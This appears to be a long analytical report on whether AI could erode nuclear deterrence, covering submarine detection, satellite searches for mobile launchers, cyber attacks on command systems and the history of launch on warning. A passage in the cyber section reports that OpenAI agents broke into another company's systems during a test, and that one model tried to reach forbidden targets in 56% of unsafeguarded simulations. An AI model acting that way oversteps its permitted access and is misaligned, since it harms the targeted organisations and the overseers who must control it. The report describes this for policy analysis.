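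Pimpale argues that an attacker can deal with cloud by waiting for a clear day. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and all four were in daylight with little cloud at the same time for only 64 of 8,760 hours. Lasers would improve the odds because they also work at night. But a fleet in the open ocean is much harder to catch under clear skies than four bases, and an attacker who hasn't found the submarines can't know when the sky above them is clear. Waiting for clear skies is more plausible in a small enclosed sea.

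Pimpale's most speculative hope is a detector for neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and that no shielding can stop. He points to an experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg, but that detector stood about 20 metres from the core of a power station. At 100 km, the stream from the same reactor would be 25 million times thinner, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller. Pimpale thinks the method might eventually improve on today's detectors 10,000-fold, which would still not be enough. He suggests that quantum effects could improve it further, but he calls them speculative.

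A threatened navy can respond faster than the timing argument assumes, because it does not have to build new submarines. A captain can slow down and dive deeper the same day. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a navy could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine. Stefanick adds that a state can install sensors and drones more easily off its own coast than off a distant enemy's, so the same technology is likely to protect missile submarines before it endangers them.

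Pimpale replies that AI could give one side a lead of many years, enough to outpace the other's countermeasures. He considers mass production the biggest uncertainty, because much manufacturing know-how is unwritten and hard for AI to learn. His forecast seems to overestimate the attacker's prospects in the open ocean, because the limits there are physical and lower costs do little to overcome them.

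Underwater drones may matter more for following submarines than for finding them. A drone that picked up a submarine as it left port could in theory report its position for weeks. But Fetter and Sankaran argue that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has drone projects that could contribute, including the long-range Manta Ray, whose prototype completed tests in water in 2024. Nobody has shown that these drones can follow a submarine in operation.

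Narrow seas favour underwater drones, and China is investing heavily there. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that Chinese underwater drones could transform the naval balance in the Indo-Pacific, with the greatest challenge in places like the Taiwan Strait. He thought China could easily take the lead in deploying new undersea technology over the next 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity than the United States and tolerates imperfect systems. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a planned five-layer sensor network across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests that the world's oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

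In a war over Taiwan, attack submarines would have to enter those waters, but American missile submarines could stay in the open ocean and hit their targets from there. Cote (2019) notes that hopes or fears of a transparent ocean have recurred for decades, and judges the latest round unfounded "at least from a US perspective".

### Watching launchers from orbit

A truck carrying a long-range missile is far easier to see than a submarine. Optical satellites take sharp pictures of it, but only in daylight and through gaps in the cloud. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such gaps occur over land in about 30% of hours on average. The company Planet has 21 satellites that can photograph a given spot about six times a day, and it plans to raise that to 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes.

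Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. One mode takes still images of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by the small change in frequency of their echoes. A Canadian satellite has used the second mode to detect cars travelling at only 8 km/h. Once a launcher parks, that mode no longer detects it, and an analyst must find it among other parked trucks in the still images.

Continuous radar coverage used to be unaffordable. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office estimate that 21 large satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. The satellites would have imaged a given area at most 40% of the time. Raising that to 75%, at a resolution of one metre, would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

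The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but they are about a hundred times less capable of searching wide areas than the 2007 design. Replacing the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion, not counting launch. The price of searching a given area has therefore fallen by half at most. If AI made such satellites much cheaper to build, as Pimpale predicts, it would remove a real obstacle. His argument is stronger on land than at sea, because a launcher in the open reflects radar well.

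### Telling a launcher from a truck

Human analysts could not study all these images in time, so a search would depend on automated recognition, which ordinary traffic makes difficult. Fetter and Sankaran cite a calculation in which a program that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers still produces about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million ordinary vehicles per launcher. If the program had to consider only heavy trucks, and there were 5,000 of them per launcher, the same error rate would produce one false target for every two real ones. A state can make the search harder by making its launchers look like ordinary trucks. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would fit inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common semi-trailer truck.

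AI programs can also be highly confident when they are wrong. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. The result, which became public in 2021, illustrates what can happen when a wartime scene differs from the training images, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems.

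A state can deliberately fool AI that searches images for its launchers. Tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and a change designed to fool one network often fools others. A state might therefore develop camouflage against a rival's program without seeing the program. Researchers have repeatedly broken the defences against these tricks, and neither side can count on winning. Generative AI also helps the side that is hiding. If satellites try to locate launchers by their radio traffic, a state could use it to broadcast hundreds of convincing fake transmissions for each real one.

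Satellites can show a launcher entering a tunnel, but not where it stops or which exit it will use. Pimpale concedes that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. He still expects satellites and AI to find most dispersed launchers, because the side with better AI could adapt faster than the side hiding them.

Fetter and Sankaran are more doubtful, partly because an attacker can't rehearse the search. A disarming strike has to work the first time, but the defender may save its best camouflage for wartime, and the attacker can't correct its software in the middle of a nuclear attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers needed 11 software changes before the Patriot missile defence system could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

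### Hitting a launcher that keeps moving

Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, it can drive away while the attacking missile is in the air. If the launcher moves at speed *v* and the warhead arrives *t* hours after the last sighting, the launcher is somewhere within a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of π(*vt*)². The time *t* includes the age of the last image at launch and the missile's flight time.

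This example assumes that a launcher drives at 40 km/h and that a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, so each warhead covers about 28 square kilometres. The warhead counts are minimums because circles must overlap to cover an area completely.

| Age of last sighting | Missile flight time | Area to strike | Warheads if the launcher can go anywhere | Warheads if it must stay on one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
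| none (continuous tracking) | 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 | 3 |
| none (continuous tracking) | 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
| 7 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,910 km² | 68 | 9 |
| 48 minutes | 30 minutes | 8,490 km² | about 300 | 18 |

The results for continuous tracking and a 30-minute flight agree with Fetter and Sankaran, who estimate several to a dozen warheads per launcher on a single road and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive off-road. If launchers moved at 20 km/h, every area in the table would be a quarter as large.

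An attack on 100 launchers dispersed across open country would require at least 4,500 warheads if the missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, and the United States has about 1,770 deployed. If they took 10 minutes, it would need about 500, which it could spare. Firing missiles from close by therefore matters as much as having better satellites, and a state that worries about its launchers has reason to watch for submarines near its coast.

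Sending the missile the launcher's new position during flight would also shrink the area. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive these updates, according to Fetter and Sankaran, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also can't manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about 10 minutes into flight. Glide vehicles can change course for much longer. A stealthy drone could in principle follow a launcher and attack it directly, but the drones meant to penetrate strong air defences are still experimental.

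Submarines move more slowly than mobile missile launchers. At 5 knots, a submarine covers less than 5 km in half an hour, and Pimpale gives a one-megaton depth charge a lethal radius of 2.25 miles (3.6 km). Four such charges would be enough to cover the area the submarine could reach in that time, so a submarine on patrol depends almost entirely on staying hidden, while a launcher can also escape by driving away.

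### Why the attacker must find nearly everything at once

A single surviving submarine can destroy dozens of cities, so an attacker would need to be very confident of locating all of them. According to Pimpale, eight or nine American missile submarines are normally at sea. If an enemy had a 90% chance of locating each of nine, and the chances were independent, it would locate all of them only 39% of the time. With a 99% chance for each, it would still miss at least one about 9% of the time. The chances aren't really independent, because a flaw in the detection method might cause the attacker to miss every submarine at once, and the attacker could not discover that flaw beforehand.

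An attacker would also have to know every submarine's position in the same hour. If it sank them one by one, the survivors could fire as soon as their government understood what was happening. A long conventional war might allow slower attrition, and the US Navy's Maritime Strategy of 1986 called for hunting Soviet missile submarines from the start of a war. But such a campaign would give the losing side time to notice and decide what to do with its remaining submarines.

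The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that a disarming strike could succeed. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled an American surprise attack on Russian forces at a low state of alert. According to Pimpale, the attack needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets, including the garrisons of the mobile launchers. Submarine-launched missiles would hit the garrisons and airfields within minutes, and other weapons would then hit the silos. Lieber and Press doubted that Russian leaders could react in time, because absorbing the warning and responding would take them at least 15 minutes.

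That plan strikes the launchers in their garrisons, so it hardly depends on tracking them on the road. It also requires about 1,100 more warheads than the United States now deploys, though greater accuracy might reduce the number. Russia and China still keep most launchers in garrison in peacetime, and Pimpale's scenario is also a surprise attack, in which the attacker would need to find only the submarines at sea. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a satellite that can't follow launchers on the road may still detect crews preparing to leave, and an enemy that believed war was imminent could be tempted to strike before they got away.

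In a 2017 article, Lieber and Press argued that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the side hunting submarines. Pimpale observes that they did not examine the underwater technologies in depth. Stefanick did, and reached the opposite conclusion.

Pimpale relaxes the standard by adding missile defence, since an attacker that could shoot down the surviving warheads could miss a submarine or two. The United States has 44 interceptors of the relevant kind, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing two at each warhead would stop about 18 of 22, and a single submarine could launch more than that. He proposes a network of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which he thinks AI could make affordable. A rival would see the network going up and could respond with more warheads, but it would have no such warning if the attacker only improved its software for finding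 submarines.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani conclude that AI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence, because a government would need to be nearly certain that it could eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate. The evidence on submarines supports this conclusion better when the target is the United States than when it is a state with one or two submarines at sea.

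### Smaller and noisier fleets

A fleet of nine submarines is hard to eliminate because an enemy must find them all, but a state with only one has little such protection. An enemy with a 90% chance of finding each submarine has a 90% chance of finding that state's entire fleet, and a higher chance if the submarine is noisy.

China is the most important case. Its Type 094 missile submarines are usually considered noisier than Russia's, and Stefanick writes that both countries keep their missile submarines near home because American attack submarines could detect them. He places the Chinese patrol areas mainly in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, possibly extending into the Bohai Gulf, where the very shallow water makes it harder for a submarine to hide. Aircraft, surface ships and mines protect these waters, so an American submarine would take a considerable risk by entering them.

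The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send. It had 96 in 1985 and 50 by late 2022, and they would have many other tasks in a war. A retired US naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the Navy to be highly confident of finding them in a crisis. Beijing can't rely on that assessment, because the Navy keeps its current tracking ability secret. Attacks on China's ordinary submarines in the same waters could also look like the start of a campaign against its missile submarines.

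Stefanick's study covers only China, Russia and the United States, so any assessment of other states has to rest on the size of their forces and their geography. If India sent its few sea-based warheads out on one submarine, a rival would have only one vessel to find and could start looking at the port. In a crisis, Pakistan would have to move its warheads out of storage before anyone struck the depots, and cheap satellites make those preparations easier to see. India, its main rival, would need frequent satellite coverage of its own or from a partner to take advantage of this.

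North Korea may be the most vulnerable to automated search. Its territory is about 120,000 square kilometres, less than a hundredth of Russia's, so a given set of satellites could image each road far more often than in Russia. Reuters reported in 2018 that the US military was training AI to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or other adversaries were preparing to launch a missile. Fetter and Sankaran warn that Russia or China might help North Korea fool such programs.

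## Could AI-enabled cyber attack disable a nuclear command system?

An undetected submarine can't retaliate if the order to fire never reaches it. Much of the literature on nuclear strategy treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, but Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, points out that weaknesses in command systems undermine that assumption. AI is making cyber attacks on these weaknesses cheaper and faster. Public evidence suggests that an attacker might delay a nuclear state's response but is unlikely to prevent it permanently. Most of that evidence comes from outsiders, because governments keep secret both the flaws in their own command systems and what they know about their rivals'.

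### What an intruder could reach

James Acton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. His *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) distinguishes cyber espionage, which copies data but otherwise leaves a system alone, from cyber attack, which corrupts data or makes it unavailable. In principle, an attack could affect any part of a command system.

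| Part | What a successful attack could cause | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Missing or false reports of an attack | A second, physically different kind of sensor |
| Communications | Late or lost orders | Several unrelated routes, including aircraft and radio |
| Decision support | A wrong picture of the attack or of the state's own forces | People who check the picture against other sources |
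| Launch control | Weapons that do not respond to a valid order | Isolated equipment and crews who can act by hand |

The main worry is that a cyber attack could stop a state's nuclear weapons from firing, rather than let hackers fire them. Acton thinks a state is unlikely to try to detonate another's weapons, and that it is unclear whether a terrorist group could acquire the means to do so.

Isolating nuclear networks from other networks keeps most intruders out. Acton thinks nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but technical experts broadly agree that perfect security is impossible, even for a network with no physical connection to others. Full isolation is also hard to achieve. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the networks used for nuclear and conventional operations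 may be connected.

Old hardware also gives some protection, because an analogue circuit has no software to corrupt. The United States is giving up part of that protection. According to Schneider and colleagues, it began a modernisation in 2017 that includes more than $77 billion to replace analogue equipment with digital. But keeping the old equipment has risks, because ageing parts break down and operators may mistake a breakdown for an attack.

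Redundancy matters most if an intruder gets in. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites an estimate that US nuclear command consists of more than 250 separate systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Many do different jobs, so the number overstates how many backups there are. Still, a single piece of malware would be unlikely to work equally well against every route an order could take.

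For these reasons, Acton calls a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down a rival's command system "fanciful". Given enough time, a state could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to use its weapons. He argues that an attacker would have a "pause button" at best, and a real cyber weapon would probably achieve less.

A pause in communications could still matter a great deal to a state that relies on silos. If its crews could not receive orders for 40 minutes, missiles with a 30-minute flight time would arrive before it could launch. A submarine at sea could still fire the next day, so the pause would defeat launch on warning but leave retaliation from hidden forces almost intact. An attacker might also blind the warning system just before a strike, or disrupt the retaliation so that fewer missiles arrive together, making them easier to defend against.

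But the attacker could not rehearse a cyber attack, just as it could not rehearse the search for launchers. It would have to tailor its software to one network, using intelligence that might be wrong, and a trial run could lead the defender to find and repair the flaw the software exploits.

### What the public tests of AI measure

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded.

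A month later, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a newer version of the same model took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the second simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is closer to military equipment than an office network is. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the newest models have since beaten both trends.

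These targets were easy in important respects. The institute gave the models network access at the start, no defenders tried to stop them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute says it cannot tell whether the models could attack well-defended systems.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for its GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that in September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.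 *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

No public test of AI hacking has involved a nuclear command system. Anyone can obtain a browser and study it for months, whereas the equipment in a missile command post is rare, secret and largely cut off from other networks. Even a model that is good at finding flaws needs the equipment, or information about it, to examine. Better AI might help an attacker's spies learn how the system was built, and would shorten the attacker's work once they had. The system's owner has an advantage because it can search the whole system with the same tools.

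### Why fear can outrun capability

A state that searches its networks and finds no intruder can't be sure that none is there. Acton notes that leaders might discover a sophisticated attack only when they tried to launch and failed. Leaders who believe a rival is skilled enough to hide an attack can reasonably suspect one without any sign of it. A false missile warning ends when no missiles arrive, but a false belief that hackers have disabled the launch system has no such end point and can persist throughout a crisis.

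An accidental breakdown can feed suspicion of a cyber attack, because operators who would otherwise take the blame have a motive to blame an enemy. Public statements can add to it. In a June 2026 speech, CIA director John Ratcliffe called the most advanced AI models a "digital nuclear weapon", according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, and Chinese or Russian planners could hardly ignore that comparison.

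Undetected attacks can also make a state too confident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a government might enter a confrontation unaware that a rival had already compromised its systems, with both sides expecting to win.

Detected intrusions raise a different problem, because spying looks like preparation for attack. In a crisis, each side has a defensive reason to search the other's command system for signs that it is preparing a nuclear strike. If the other side finds the intruding software, it may not have time during the crisis to work out what the software does. Even if the software can only copy data, it got past the defences, and other software could have entered by the same route. The copied data might also include the positions of mobile launchers, which are hard to find by satellite. The US Navy avoids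 that risk for its missile submarines by not tracking them on patrol, so only the people aboard know where they are.

An intruder's identity may be as unclear as its purpose. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. White House official Richard Clarke said the government "assumed" Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American nuclear networks today, so software Washington found during a crisis with one of them might belong to another.

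AI agents could also carry out an intrusion that no government ordered. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. When OpenAI later simulated similar conditions without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. None of these targets was military, but American and Chinese experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival was responsible (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

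The available evidence only partly shows how much this worries Beijing and Moscow. Acton cites the Chinese scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware that intruders might get into China's nuclear command system. Russian experts have disagreed in public. Three of them, including a retired general of the missile forces, judged that the command system for long-range nuclear forces was isolated and probably not vulnerable, though they thought the radio links to warning satellites were more exposed. Another, Sergey Rogov, thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole system.

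### Satellites that serve two kinds of war

Leaders might lose their warning or communications in a conventional war even if the enemy did not intend to attack their nuclear forces. *For Better or For Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls the overlap between conventional and nuclear systems "entanglement". An enemy has good reason to attack the satellites a military uses to communicate, and some of those satellites may also carry nuclear orders or watch for missile launches. The danger has grown because militaries have better weapons for attacking such systems and more plans to use them, while the United States has cut spare capacity in its nuclear command system to save money.

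A new conventional weapon can create a new target, and Acton gives long-range glide weapons as an example. Ground radars would largely miss them, but warning satellites would detect their launch. If the United States deployed them with conventional warheads, Russia's nuclear warning satellites would also help to warn of conventional strikes, so American commanders would have a reason to attack the satellites.

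Losing warning satellites would be worst for a state that planned to launch on warning. Chinese leaders who meant to ride out an attack could still retaliate without the satellites. If they depended on launching before impact, losing the satellites would make them fear losing their missiles as well. A faster launch posture would thus make China's missiles less vulnerable to a first strike, but it would also make the loss of warning satellites more dangerous for China in any conventional war with the United States.

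The United States could misread an attack in a different way, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Washington does not expect anyone to disarm it. But its missile defences use data from its early-warning system, so it might mistake a cyber attack on that system for preparation for a nuclear strike. US policy at the time explicitly allowed for a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems.

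Some scholars think the danger is exaggerated. Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, argue that entanglement theory depends on the false logic of "use it or lose it", and that states have often used dual-capable systems in war without causing nuclear escalation. That record is reassuring about firing a missile that could have carried a nuclear warhead, but less so about blinding a nuclear power's warning satellites, because that also takes away the information its leaders would need to stay calm.

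### "Left of launch"

American plans to stop missiles before they take off give Russia and China a concrete reason for concern. The Pentagon calls such operations "left of launch" because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. They include cyber attack, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. Under President Obama, the United States used cyber operations against North Korean missile tests, but they did not stop the programme.

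A 2019 Pentagon review then made attacks on enemy missiles part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and the protection of likely targets. It covered threats from "revisionist powers", meaning Russia and China, as well as "rogue states". The general in charge of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump has ordered, has since said that left-of-launch counterattacks, meant to stop missiles before launch, will be a core part of it. Other governments can't count on the United States waiting until an enemy has struck, although the word "counterattacks" could mean that.

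Russia and China have jointly criticised means of destroying missiles before launch, together with "the infrastructure that supports their employment", in a passage quoted by The New Republic. That infrastructure would include command systems. To Moscow and Beijing, attacks on missiles and command systems look like the first half of a disarming strike, after which Golden Dome would intercept the surviving missiles. The methods that the United States tried on North Korean tests would probably achieve much less against two large arsenals with redundant command systems. The New Republic's evidence that AI is entering these plans is also fairly thin, consisting largely of job advertisements and contractors' claims.

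The wargame by Schneider and colleagues suggests that the greatest danger of such a capability may be its effect on the judgement of the state that has it. They divided 115 teams into four groups. Some teams learned that they could probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, others that the enemy could do this to them, others both, and the rest neither. In the more intense of two crises, 21% of the teams with only the offensive tool used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both the tool and the vulnerability. No team without the tool did. Each of these two groups had about 25 teams, so the percentages represent only a handful of decisions. The other results also support this interpretation. More than 30% of the teams without the tool included one in their plans anyway, and 39 of the 43 teams that planned attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces included a cyber attack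 on its command system.

### What a state can do when it doubts its own network

Launch on warning does little to help a state that distrusts its sensors or its links to its forces, because both must work within minutes. Such a state can add backup systems, delegate the authority to fire, automate the launch, or plan to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

Of these measures, only extra sensors and independent communication routes leave leaders with as much time to decide as before, but they are slow and expensive to build. Delegating launch authority is quicker, but Acton sees a particular danger in doing so out of fear of hackers, because the officers who could order a launch without any electronic communications are numerous and fairly junior. A state might also remove the electronic locks from its weapons, fearing that an intruder could use them to block a valid order. An automatic system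 would remove the vulnerable link but would still depend on sensors that an enemy might deceive.

A state that uses nuclear weapons earlier might be trying to disarm its rival first, but Acton thinks a limited strike meant to frighten the rival into backing down is more likely. In the wargame, teams that knew their command system was vulnerable tended to delegate authority and automate instead. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyber attack alone could have started a nuclear war.

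### Whether silence should mean waiting

When communications fail in a crisis, waiting may be the sensible response. The failure itself doesn't destroy any weapons, communications can be restored, and a leader who launches without warning data is guessing whether an attack is under way.

Schelling's rule for deciding whether to fire on an alarm supports waiting in most cases. Suppose leaders estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is starting in a given hour. They think there is a 90% chance that an attacker would silence a particular communications link, which also fails by itself in 1 hour out of 100. If the link goes silent, the chance of an attack is only about 8%, far below the 80% or 95% the rule required in the earlier examples.

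Losing several links at once is stronger evidence of an attack than losing one. If a second link fails as often as the first, for unrelated reasons, and an attacker would silence both 90% of the time, losing both in the same hour raises the chance that an attack is under way to about 90%. If a power failure or a bad software update also silences both links in 1 hour out of 1,000, that chance falls to about 45%. Leaders therefore need to know what their backups share with the main system, and replacing varied old equipment with standard digital parts makes that harder to work out.

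The evidence on how people behave when their command system is vulnerable is mixed. Among players who knew that the enemy could disable their command system and who could not do the same in return, 60% in the milder crisis and 48% in the more intense one thought the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some held back because they doubted that their weapons would work, which is different from choosing to wait. The players also faced a known weakness during a three-hour game, in which their command system did not suddenly go silent and they received no report of incoming missiles.

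The contrary evidence is older and comes from officers with real responsibilities. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied American nuclear command in the early Cold War, found in interviews that they tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton cites the interviews but cautions that blackouts are now far less likely and that the United States no longer delegates launch authority. National leaders can usually check other sources to find out why communications have gone silent, but an isolated commander often can't. A state that delegates launch authority because it fears losing communications therefore relies on the people least able to find out what a silence means.

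## Which states have adopted launch on warning, and did doubt about survival cause it?

The United States and Russia can both fire their silo missiles on warning, and China is building the means to do the same. No state's history fully fits the idea that doubt about its forces' survival causes this posture. If it were the cause, the doubt should have come before the posture, officials should have given it as their reason, and a government that regained its confidence should have gone back to waiting for an attack to land before firing.

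### The United States: an idea older than the fear

American officials were considering launch on warning by 1959, three years before the Air Force put its first Minuteman missiles into silos. That year Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and science adviser, told President Eisenhower that sensors able to detect Soviet missile launches would leave time to fire American missiles before the attack destroyed them. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, documents the objections that soon followed. In 1960 planners at the National Security Council pointed out that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, and they wanted detectors that would report actual nuclear explosions.

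Confidence in silos at first reduced interest in early warning, as the thesis predicts. In 1962 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, refused to deploy the first warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. A witness recalled him furiously telling a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Yet in 1961 he had assured a senator that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to assess an attack, consult the president and launch part of the force.

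Doubt came back later in the decade. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, considered a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silos to keep the missiles from launching. They thought launching on warning was the best military response but politically unacceptable. American officials then began to fear that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its very large SS-9 missiles and use them against the silos.

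Paul Nitze, a veteran official who was helping to negotiate arms limits with Moscow, reasoned in 1970 much like the planners in the invented example. He thought a vulnerable silo force meant Washington had to build a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or move all its missiles to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but admitted the country might "be forced" into it. Moving the missiles to sea would have solved the problem without shortening anyone's time to decide, but the United States did not do it.

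The timing suggests that fear for the silos was not the only reason for launch on warning. In 1971 the Defense Department's most cautious estimate was that Soviet forces would begin to threaten the silos in the mid-1970s, and the intelligence agencies expected the threat later. But Blair, the former launch officer whose timeline appears above, recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, as the first warning satellites came into service. Planners prepare for threats before they arrive, so fear could still have been a cause, but Blair's account suggests that the new American satellites mattered as much as the new Soviet missiles.

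American officials did not doubt their second strike as a whole. At a White House meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, argued that the United States could answer an attack on the silos with submarines and bombers. He and the Pentagon's leaders wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the silos would be empty when its warheads arrived. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it might not hurt to look irrational. According to the National Security Archive, a RAND report that year similarly recommended developing an unannounced ability to launch once an attack had been assessed, but judged the silo missiles too unimportant to justify ever having to make that decision.

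In 1978 the Carter administration studied launch under attack and rejected it as a solution to the vulnerability of missile silos. Defense Department analysts warned that the president might have only minutes to decide, and that if communications with the president failed, someone would have to pass the authority quickly to a successor who already understood the warning system. Before becoming defence secretary, Harold Brown had argued that the prospect of a launch on warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". His department now described launch under attack as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, and the option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979 with Minuteman missiles only.

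William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, wanted the launch option removed. He thought the warning system was not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He also noticed that the planners had aimed the missiles mostly at Soviet silos, which would be empty by then, and that the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. His advice was not followed. Strategic Air Command then persuaded Brown that the war plan's objectives required bombers and submarines too, although submarines at sea did not need to launch quickly. A military organisation's wish to hit all of its targets can explain that expansion, but fear for the silos cannot.

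Even the American officials who managed launch on warning were unsure that it would work. A 1981 Pentagon study found that, with American forces already on high alert, warning, decision and orders could not fit into the 3.5 minutes between the first Soviet submarine missile breaking the surface and the first attacks on the American command system. President Reagan's nuclear directive, NSDD 13, kept the option anyway. American policy was to leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what the United States would do, without relying on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

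The United States kept this posture after the Soviet Union collapsed. George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 against keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither took the silo missiles off alert. Burr notes that since 1996 Congress had also barred presidents from doing so on their own. The missiles remain as ready as before, although the 2022 guidance, under which presidents need not rely on launching under attack, is still in force. The State Department has also denied that the country has a launch-on-warning doctrine, in a fact sheet cited by War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*.

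War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* uses published figures for missile accuracy and silo hardness to argue that American silo missiles would survive an attack, so launching them early adds no deterrence. If that is right, the United States keeps a dangerous option to protect missiles that don't need it. Doubt about the silos got launch under attack into the war plan in 1979, but it does not explain why the option is still there. A government that adopts the option today may not be able to drop it once its submarines seem safe.

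### The Soviet Union and Russia

Historians know far less about Moscow's reasons, because very few Soviet planning documents are public. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners around 1970 considered whether to strike first, launch on warning or ride out an attack. They thought American forces were too widely dispersed for a first strike to destroy. Riding out an attack would give leaders time to choose their response. The planners initially ruled out launching on warning because their sensors were too poor, regardless of whether they thought their missiles would survive an attack.

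Soviet representatives abroad, however, suggested that their country might launch on warning. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed the Soviet institute for the study of the United States, told an American official that if either side received warning of an attack, it would launch the missiles in its silos without waiting. The chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, raised the same possibility in 1970. When his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should fire on signals that might be wrong, a Soviet general complained that an American officer ought to know the answer. These men may have been describing Soviet plans, or they may have been trying to deter an American attack.

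During the Carter administration, American intelligence estimated that up to 70% of Soviet long-range land missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes from their normal state. That estimate may have been premature, because Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the missiles that kept their guidance gyroscopes spinning for this purpose may not have been in service until the early 1980s. He also describes hardened Soviet silos that could fire 2.5 to 3 minutes after a nuclear strike, with a 90-second pause to let the effects pass and a 60-second launch cycle. This design points away from launch on warning, because leaders could wait for explosions on their own soil and still fire many of their missiles.

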